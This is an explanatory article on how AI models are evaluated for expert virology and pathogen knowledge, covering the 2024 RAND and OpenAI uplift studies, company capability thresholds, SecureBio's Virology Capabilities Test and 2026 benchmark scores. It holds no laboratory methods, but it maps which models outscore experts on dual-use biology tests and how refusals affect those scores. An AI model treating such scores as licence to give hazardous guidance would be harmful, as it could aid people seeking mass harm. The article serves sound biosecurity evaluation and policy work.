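# Expert-Level Virology Knowledge in AI Models and Thresholds for Dangerous Capability

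## Virology, language models and the idea of a capability threshold

Virology is the study of viruses, including how they infect cells, pass between hosts and cause disease. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text, much of it scientific. Since 2024, they have answered specialist questions about virology laboratory work better than most virologists who tried the same questions. Companies and governments watch for this ability because knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine could also help someone build a weapon. Many leading developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level of ability in biology. These safeguards limit misuse and include refusals, filters on answers, checks on users and protection of the model's files. Researchers still disagree about how to tell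 when a model has reached that level.

### Why expertise counts as a barrier

Virology is a dual-use field, meaning that people can use its results for benefit or for deliberate harm. Knowing why one strain spreads faster than another helps a health agency decide which outbreak needs attention first, but it would also interest someone who wanted to cause one. A developer cannot easily teach a model only the knowledge needed for beneficial uses, since harmful uses rely largely on the same facts.

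Biological attacks are rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) counts 36 among the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. Their median death toll was zero. The paper also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological attack failed because its members did not understand the organism they were working with.

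Biological attacks may be rare partly because few people want to carry them out, so their rarity alone does not show what stops those who do. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concluded that a lack of information was probably not the obstacle, because its researchers had found more dangerous material openly online than they expected. They thought people were more likely held back by a lack of access to a wet lab, where physical biological material is handled, or a lack of expertise in fields such as microbiology and virology.

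Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down, including hands-on skills that they learn only by doing. A restaurant cook, for example, may know that the left oven runs cold and be able to hear when the oil is hot enough. A model might well supply the equivalent of the fact about the oven in a chat message, but learning to recognize the sound of hot oil takes practice. Researchers dispute how much protection the need for hands-on skill gives, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tests that rely on it create false security.

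### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing AI and biological weapons often conflate three claims: that a model answers expert questions, that it helps a person succeed, and that it raises the risk of an attack.

To find out whether a model can answer expert questions, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers also look for an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. For example, a driving-theory test of 50 questions could serve as a benchmark. If driving instructors averaged 45 without notes, the expert baseline would be 45, and it would probably be higher if they could use the handbook.

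Whether a model helps a person succeed depends partly on the person, who has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and act on a right one. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. If people with only the internet mend four bicycles in ten, and people who also have a model mend six, the uplift is two in ten. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which people are randomly assigned to get the model or not, so that the groups differ in talent or motivation only by chance. Much of the concern is about novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, though each study defines the term differently.

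Whether a model raises the risk of an attack depends on much that no test measures. Somebody must want to cause mass harm, get hold of materials and a place to work, and escape notice. The model must also supply something that person lacked and could not have found elsewhere. No experiment can reproduce all of these conditions, so analysts reason from evidence about separate parts, and a finding about one part may not hold for another. A model could outscore every virologist on a test and still be useless to a beginner who cannot judge its advice. Another could help beginners a good deal but barely increase the danger, because suppliers still refused to sell to them. A study in which beginners gain nothing also leaves open what a trained biologist might gain.

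A low benchmark score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the work, so its developer can rule out danger on the grounds that the model is too weak to help much. A high score removes that argument but does not show that the model is dangerous.

### Two studies of January 2024

By 2023 several groups had shown that chatbots would produce information relevant to biological weapons, but they had not established whether a chatbot was more useful for this than a search engine. In January 2024 two organisations published studies that tried to find out.

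Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models. Four specialists in biology and four in security then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

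Each plan received one rating for biological feasibility and another for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two using a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 and 1 therefore scores 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The choice makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05. The judges found none of the plans satisfactory.

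The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because its comparison group had only four teams. The published scores yield a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, and the best plan of all fifteen came from one of these, whose members knew language models well but had no background in biology. Mouton and colleagues attributed that result to the team's diligent reading of published papers, and noted that the plan had not gone through the final round of judging, which lowered every other team's score. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and one of them refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web.

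Mouton and colleagues judged attack planning to be beyond the models of the day, but said they had not measured how far beyond. RAND publicly drew the broader conclusion that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the fair objection that this might be an overstatement, since RAND had tested only whether a model helps people write a plan.

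OpenAI's larger study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

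Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than biologists without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 saved neither group any time. The biologists used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version with its refusals, so the biologists' larger gains do not show that experts benefit more.

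None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it compared. Testing many outcomes raises the odds that one will look significant by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. The company described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

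OpenAI was also uneasy about the statistics because conventional methods guard against reporting an effect that does not exist. It argued that in a warning system, missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm, because it defeats the system's purpose. OpenAI also tried treating an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI could not say how large an increase would amount to a meaningful rise in risk.

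Both studies set tasks for which the internet was already a good resource. One RAND team remarked that its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. If a model and a search engine perform equally well on such tasks, the result is weak evidence about the expertise that OpenAI had named as a more likely bottleneck. Researchers lacked a harder test of the practical judgement that specialists have and search engines rarely return, with specialists' own scores for comparison. They also wanted a test they could repeat. Human studies are expensive, and each new round exposes more people to sensitive material, whereas a developer can put the same questions to every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, was an attempt to meet both needs.

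### How thresholds entered company policy

Before either study appeared, developers had begun to write down what they would do about a dangerous model. Their plans used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might decide in March to add filters to any model that lets beginners do a specialist's work, and then test its October model against that rule.

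The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could make the expertise widely available, its developer would have to prevent users from getting such help and protect the model's files from theft. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. One that could not protect the files would have to stop building more such models until it could. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, because the burdensome measures would apply only if tests found the ability. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and it worried that tests might constantly produce false alarms.

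Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, with METR's advice. Anthropic (2023) modelled its "AI safety levels" on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that the analogy is weak at the upper AI levels, which describe systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the top biosafety levels deal with existing organisms. Anthropic placed its current model, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 would apply once access to a model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic set out to test for this risk first in the area of biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning that November in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said developers can predict that models will improve but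 not when a particular skill will arrive, so they need frequent tests and an "if-then" rule ready beforehand.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risk largely by whom a model could help. A model that helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat would count as medium risk. One that enabled a person with a single introductory course to do so would be high risk, and one that enabled anyone to do so would be critical. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It called these levels speculative, which was reasonable because it did not publish its own study of uplift until six weeks later.

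Governments then took up the idea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish the point at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to an updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to set measurable tiers of risk.

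The companies' wording on biology had largely converged. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, found in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that companies used slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

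That sentence is hard to apply mainly because nobody has agreed how much help is "significant", and because the comparison depends on which resources a company chooses. In the versions the Forum collected, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model may look like a small step beyond the last, even as the total help available grows. A fixed year avoids that problem but becomes less realistic as time passes. Anthropic had recognised part of this in 2023, when it ruled that other companies' language models should not count towards the baseline.

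The Frontier Model Forum did not expect any single test to show whether a model had crossed the threshold, and it could not yet say which combination of tests would. Developers therefore have to decide on partial evidence. Acting on every high score may burden medical research to prevent a danger that does not exist, but if developers wait for proof, it may come only when an attack happens. That risk is the main argument for precautionary action, which means acting on a credible sign of serious harm before the harm is proved or has happened. Developers and governments still have to decide whether a score above the expert baseline is enough of a signal, or whether someone must first show that real people do better with the model's help. They also have to decide whether such a signal calls for more testing, stronger safeguards or withholding the model.

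## The Virology Capabilities Test: models against virologists

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A virologist would normally take such a problem to a more experienced colleague. The researchers put the questions to virologists and language models, and most of the models scored higher than the virologists.

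Models had already outscored human experts on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of textbook-style knowledge. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% and the experts 60%, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. In Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the Virology Capabilities Test study, said it had been unclear whether models could also give practical help by interpreting images or supplying the advice that experienced colleagues pass on in person.

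### How SecureBio built the test

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio says it recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. It recruited some by email and others at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. They wrote questions based on problems from their own laboratories, and other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with a web search and dropped those they could answer.

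The virologists submitted more than 500 questions, and 322 survived. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 consist of text alone.

SecureBio counts 68 experts who contributed to the original pool of more than 500 questions. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott credit 57 virologists with helping to develop the test. Their figure refers to the finished test, so it may include only those whose questions were kept, but they do not say how they counted.

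The web-search filter dealt with a weakness of the two January 2024 studies, whose tasks people could do quite well with the internet alone. But because SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching, people without training were bound to do badly on the rest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later found that novices with only the internet averaged 5.1%. A model's advantage over a search engine is therefore probably larger on this test than on laboratory questions in general, many of which a search can answer.

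Even so, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged the test substantially more informative than the two other public tests that developers used most. They thought many questions in one of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled those in a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, includes a section in which models look for errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

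### The virologists' baseline

To establish an expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each one questions from those areas. No virologist answered a question they had helped write or review. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The experts' average score was 22.1%.

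Matching questions to specialties helped the virologists. Someone who has spent years on one group of methods may know little about another and would probably have scored lower on a random selection of questions.

The ban on consulting colleagues put the virologists at a disadvantage. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalled that solving a laboratory problem as a doctoral student often meant showing the results to several people who knew the technique. The baseline therefore measures what virologists can do in half an hour without the help they would ordinarily seek first.

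Images do not seem to explain the experts' low average. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses 22% as the expert score for the 101 text-only questions. SecureBio has since revised the test, and experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the new version, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### All-or-nothing scoring

The marking explains much more. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. For example, if a question for bakers listed six possible reasons why a loaf failed to rise, two of them correct, a baker who chose both correct reasons and one wrong one would get no marks. Reflection AI expresses the rule as an average in which a question counts as 1 if the selected statements exactly match the correct ones, and as 0 otherwise.

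Each question is therefore a series of true-or-false judgements, all of which have to be right. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all *k* statements right is *pᵏ*. With six statements, an accuracy of 78% on each gives full marks on 0.78⁶, or about 22.5%, of questions, which is close to the virologists' average. Raising the accuracy by nine percentage points, to 87%, nearly doubles the score to 0.87⁶, or about 43.4%, which is close to the score of OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 study.

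The size of the effect depends on how many statements a question has:

| Statements in the question | Full marks at 78% accuracy per statement | Full marks at 87% accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.0% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 22.5% | 43.4% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 24.8% |

These accuracies are illustrative and don't come from the virologists' answers. Judgements about one experiment are also unlikely to be independent, because a virologist who identifies the fault may get every statement right, while one who misses it may get several wrong. If mistakes cluster in this way, a score of 22% corresponds to an accuracy below 78% on each statement. The example still shows that a virologist who scores 22% may be right about most of the individual statements, and that scoring twice as high does not mean knowing twice as much.

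The same rule makes guessing almost useless. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six statements would get full marks on one question in 64.

SecureBio designed the questions so that a model can also choose a single answer from a list or reply in its own words for an examiner to mark. Ho and Berg note that models scored higher in both formats than when they had to select all the correct statements. Since the virologists used the select-all format, only a model's score in that format is comparable with their 22.1%.

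Refusals can also distort the comparison. When Reflection AI ran the test, it marked any response that did not match the answer key as wrong, so a model that knew the answer but declined to give it would get the same mark as one that did not know it. A developer could therefore lower its model's score by adding safeguards, without removing any knowledge.

### The results in 2025

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that all but one of the leading models beat the virologists' average.

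That average came from questions in the virologists' own specialties, whereas the models answered everything. For a direct comparison, the researchers also compared each model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist had answered. A model that got 8 of 20 questions right, for instance, outscored a virologist who got 5 of the same 20 right. On this measure, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 75th. AI Frontiers adds that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile, while Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67% of the virologists and GPT-4o beat 53%.

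The matched comparison is the better evidence because it holds the questions constant. In it, GPT-4o was roughly level with the median virologist, and only o3 outscored nearly all of the virologists.

Scores were rising quickly. Chow reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 26.9% for the June 2024 version to 33.6% for the October version, and that a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 beat GPT-4o by almost ten percentage points. Newer models have since scored well above these figures.

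SecureBio dates the first model to beat the median virologist to February 2024, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro. That was a month after RAND and OpenAI published studies finding at most a mild benefit from the models of 2023. It was also several months before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so that technique cannot explain how models first overtook virologists. The exact month is uncertain because developers often update a model without changing its name, and SecureBio does not specify which version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nearly seven points from such an update.

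Even with some doubt about the month, models had probably been ahead for about a year by the time the researchers published.

### What "expert-level" means here

Press reports described the human participants as PhD-level virologists, but SecureBio required only a year of graduate-level research of those who wrote and reviewed the questions, which a doctoral student could meet. They averaged nearly six years, which suggests that most were well past that stage, but a panel of senior laboratory heads might have scored differently. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another SecureBio test, acknowledges that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert and that different groups will get different scores. The people chosen for that test had a doctorate in biology and at least two years of programming experience.

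According to SecureBio, each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists, so the test measures how often a person or model agrees with that consensus. On this reading, individual virologists were worse at identifying the consensus than the researchers had expected, and leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio calls this result "the wisdom of the crowd" and attributes it to the models having learned from the writings of a great many specialists in papers, patents and online forums.

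Some arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. Suppose three virologists each judge a statement correctly 78% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 88% of the time. On questions with six statements, the group would get full marks about 45% of the time, slightly more than o3 did. Real colleagues would gain less from voting, because they share training and so tend to make the same mistakes. But the calculation suggests that a model could outscore nearly every individual virologist while being no better than a small group of them. Such a model may add little to the help a virologist in a well-staffed department can already get from colleagues, but it could matter a great deal to someone who has no such colleagues or cannot tell them what the work is for.

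SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. In such cases the models may share a mistake, or the expert consensus may be wrong. Asking more experts of the same kind may not settle the matter, particularly since Ho and Berg describe the questions as so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

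All-or-nothing marking increases the effect of errors in the answer key. If the key were wrong about 5% of statements, and the errors were spread at random, about a quarter of six-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a candidate who knew everything would get no marks for those questions. Some errors could also help a model, if the experts and its training text shared the same misconception. Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's review process was thorough enough to rule out an error rate near half the questions. A few disputed answers would not overturn a lead as large as o3's, but they would matter more when comparing models with close scores.

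SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026 with 279 questions, 107 text-only and 172 with images. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

Answering these questions is different from doing virology. The virologists who averaged 22.1% do laboratory work for a living, and at the bench they can take longer than half an hour, ask for help, and rerun an experiment to see whether a change worked. The test also allows only one exchange, which is why Bryce Cai of SecureBio called it "pretty limited" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. In practice a person can describe a problem, try the model's advice and come back with the result, and the model may do better or worse over several rounds than its first answer suggests.

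Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a different lesson from the virologists' low scores, warning that companies have begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that a virologist skilled enough to cause serious harm would fall below them. This is a good argument against waiting for a near-perfect score before acting. But it relies on virologists having abilities the test does not measure. A model with the same score may lack those abilities, so a score of 22% does not imply the same capacity for harm in a model as in a trained virologist.

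The test focuses on virology methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. Scientists use everything the test covers in ordinary beneficial research. SecureBio still argues that the findings apply equally to the most concerning methods.

That is a reasonable guess for a model that has learned from all the available literature, because the skills overlap. It is weaker for a model whose developer has tried to remove dangerous biology from the training text. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous topics for this purpose, which developers used in designing several leading models. One of these models could do well on the test and still know little about the material that SecureBio left out of it. Checking this would take a separate and more sensitive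 test.

"Expert-level" fairly describes the results if it means that a model agrees with specialists' considered answers more often than one specialist does when working alone for half an hour. The results do not show that the model could replace a virologist in the laboratory.

### The recommendation on public access

The researchers thought the result was strong enough to justify restrictions. They argue that the ability to give expert help with highly dual-use methods is itself a dual-use technology, whatever the developer intended. SecureBio recommends that publicly available models not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, such as detailed instructions for growing organisms that require one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. Legitimate researchers would keep access. The Center for AI Safety describes a "know-your-customer" system, like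 banks' identity checks, for researchers at institutions with suitable safety procedures.

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose a version with two tiers. A new user unknown to the company would get a model with filters on dangerous biology. A researcher who showed that their work was beneficial could ask the company to remove the filters. Hendrycks told TIME that this was an alternative to shutting models down or slowing their progress, and that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months.

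Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate that a few hundred virologists come from top programmes, while hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot. They conclude that public access to expert-level models raises the risk of a biological attack "by orders of magnitude", which is part of the case for restricting access. The test cannot support such a figure because it did not measure what users can do with a model's answers or how many of them would want to cause harm.

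The more modest recommendation is justified without that estimate if expert advice might help some dangerous people and withholding a narrow part of it from the public would do little harm.

One objection is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert. SecureBio accepts that this is partly true, but responds that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where the work fails, and that its questions cover the problems virologists consider hardest to solve without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but the test gathered no evidence on what beginners can do. In 2026, Mueller and Donoughe still considered it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

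It is also hard to estimate how much restricting access to these models would hinder research. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work. A restriction in 2025 would therefore have disrupted little existing research, at least among this group, but it might have slowed the adoption of a tool they expected to help them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME that models could help scientists in countries without this expertise study local diseases. Those scientists might also find it harder to pass an identity check that relies on a well-known institution.

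The researchers sent their results to the major developers months before publishing them. OpenAI told TIME that it had added new protections against biological misuse to o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had reported its models' scores but proposed no specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment. The Center for AI Safety says that xAI, the developer of Grok, added safeguards because of the study. Chow describes a weaker commitment, in a document where xAI acknowledged the paper and said it would "potentially utilize" refusals and filters for questions about virology.

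Inglesby was not satisfied with leaving the decision to the companies, because the more responsible ones would pay for testing and safeguards while others could ignore the problem. He called for a requirement to evaluate every new model before release to make sure it could not help cause a pandemic.

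## Scores since 2025 and what a high score can show

When the Virology Capabilities Test came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 43.8%, and outperformed 94% of the virologists. A year later, SecureBio gave the same 322 questions to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed all the virologists. Only one other model SecureBio had tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

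### Scores in 2026

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, also score well above the experts. In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for its open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of the revised virology test, where experts scored 21.1%. The best of the 13 models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52%, but they answered different sets of questions. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the full original test, in which most questions involve images. Reflection AI gave Beam only the 107 text-only questions in the revised test and left out the 172 with images. If Beam got 40% of the image questions right, its score on the full revised test would be about 45%. If it could not read images at all, its score would be about 20%, though it would know just as much virology. Reflection AI warns against treating the text-only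 figure as a score on the complete test.

SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers material closer to the hazardous topics that the virology test leaves out. Its 100 text-only questions concern practical laboratory work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. All 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam highest, and so showed considerable knowledge of the subject despite any filtering of their training text.

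The expert reference score on this test is 31%. SecureBio reports only that this score exceeds the median for experts who answered questions in their own fields, so it is not the experts' average. A model that scores above 31% has therefore beaten more than half of the experts, but by an unknown margin. Small differences between models also mean little. The five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, which amounts to three answers because Reflection AI asked each model the 100 questions three times.

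SecureBio has two further text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology asks for written answers on subjects that only a few specialists know well.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight model, from Reflection AI | GPT-5.5 before release, from SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
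| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable. Reflection AI used a July 2026 release of the pathogen test, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April. Reflection AI also used three language models to mark the written answers in World-Class Biology. Even so, the best open-weight models were close to GPT-5.5 on the first two tests. The leading models have since differed more clearly on World-Class Biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%.

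Refusals can make a raw score misleading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test. If SecureBio had marked those refusals as wrong answers, the model would have scored below 10%, far below the expert reference. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, but that score is also hard to interpret because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the rest.

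### Tests that models have outgrown

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that developers relied heavily on benchmarks. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

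The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology broadly, including protocols, genetic sequences and reading figures. WMDP's makers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, so they wrote questions about textbook facts. Of the three groups, only SecureBio set out to measure the practical advice that an experienced virologist gives a colleague.

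Scores on most public biology benchmarks rose quickly. Ho and Berg found that they were mostly below experts' scores in early 2023 and approaching the maximum by mid-2025. Researchers call a test "saturated" when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored about 87% on WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0% on the biology section, slightly below the previous model's 90.9%. Those two figures don't show that xAI's models had stopped improving at biology.

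Anthropic had used "saturated" differently, applying it to the virology test because Claude Opus 4 had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably an error, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. A test can still show which model is stronger after models have outscored the experts. The virology test probably still can, although mistakes in its answer key may keep even a model that answers every question correctly well below 100%.

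Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for the questions that still separate models. The RAND researchers used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In one common version, the chance *P* that a model answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

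where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). That product is 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of answering, and about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time. The easy question is thus worth about a thirteenth as much.

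Many of the tasks that Ellison and colleagues examined were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mainly on difficult tasks, the kind the researchers expected to matter for real-world risk. A benchmark average can hide such gains because scores on the many easy questions barely change.

Closely related tests can also rank the same models differently. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on LAB-Bench's practical questions (80.7% versus 71.1%) but lower on an open-ended test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (79.6% versus 87.0%). A company that reported only one of these results could make the new model look either more or less capable in the laboratory.

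### What companies disclose

Ho and Berg could assess the public benchmarks because they could read sample questions, but they knew much less about the companies' other tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta mentioned testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

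Even Anthropic's account, the fullest of the eight, was hard to interpret. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, either with a model or with only the internet. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of the internet-only group, which had scored 25%. Taken literally, this threshold would require the group with the model to score 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the highest possible score, so Ho and Berg could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold.

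Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme might help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores seems unlikely to. Ho and Berg also pointed out that a company has a reason to test lightly or report less than it finds, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Private tests also make it difficult to compare companies; for example, outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

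Disclosure has improved since then. xAI now publishes results for a range of biological tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Mueller and Donoughe report that by early 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model documentation or risk policies. Reflection AI's comparison ran the same tests on 13 models from several developers under similar settings, but it covered only open-weight models.

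Outside evaluators have also gained earlier access. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days before its release, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and published its own account of the results. SecureBio says it follows principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. However, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. This requirement gives OpenAI more control than a reader might expect from the word "independent", though it does not show that OpenAI changed any finding.

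### How much weight a test deserves

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks tests of models above theoretical arguments as evidence of danger, but below real-world uplift studies, which in turn rank below actual incidents or near misses.

Theoretical arguments draw on past attacks, interviews with experts and what AI has done in other fields. They persuaded some researchers and funders to take the danger seriously, but they are unlikely to convince a sceptic or justify an expensive decision. Tests add repeatable measurements. Real-world uplift studies are more convincing than tests because they measure whether people succeed in a laboratory, rather than whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work.

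Incidents would give the strongest evidence, but only after terrible harm, and they might not settle the argument. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse a model successfully will be those who were already nearly capable of an attack, so investigators would have to work out whether the model's help had made the difference.

Developers still rely on tests because they cost less than uplift studies. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs far less than either. Researchers might manage one uplift study a year, and companies release several new models in that time.

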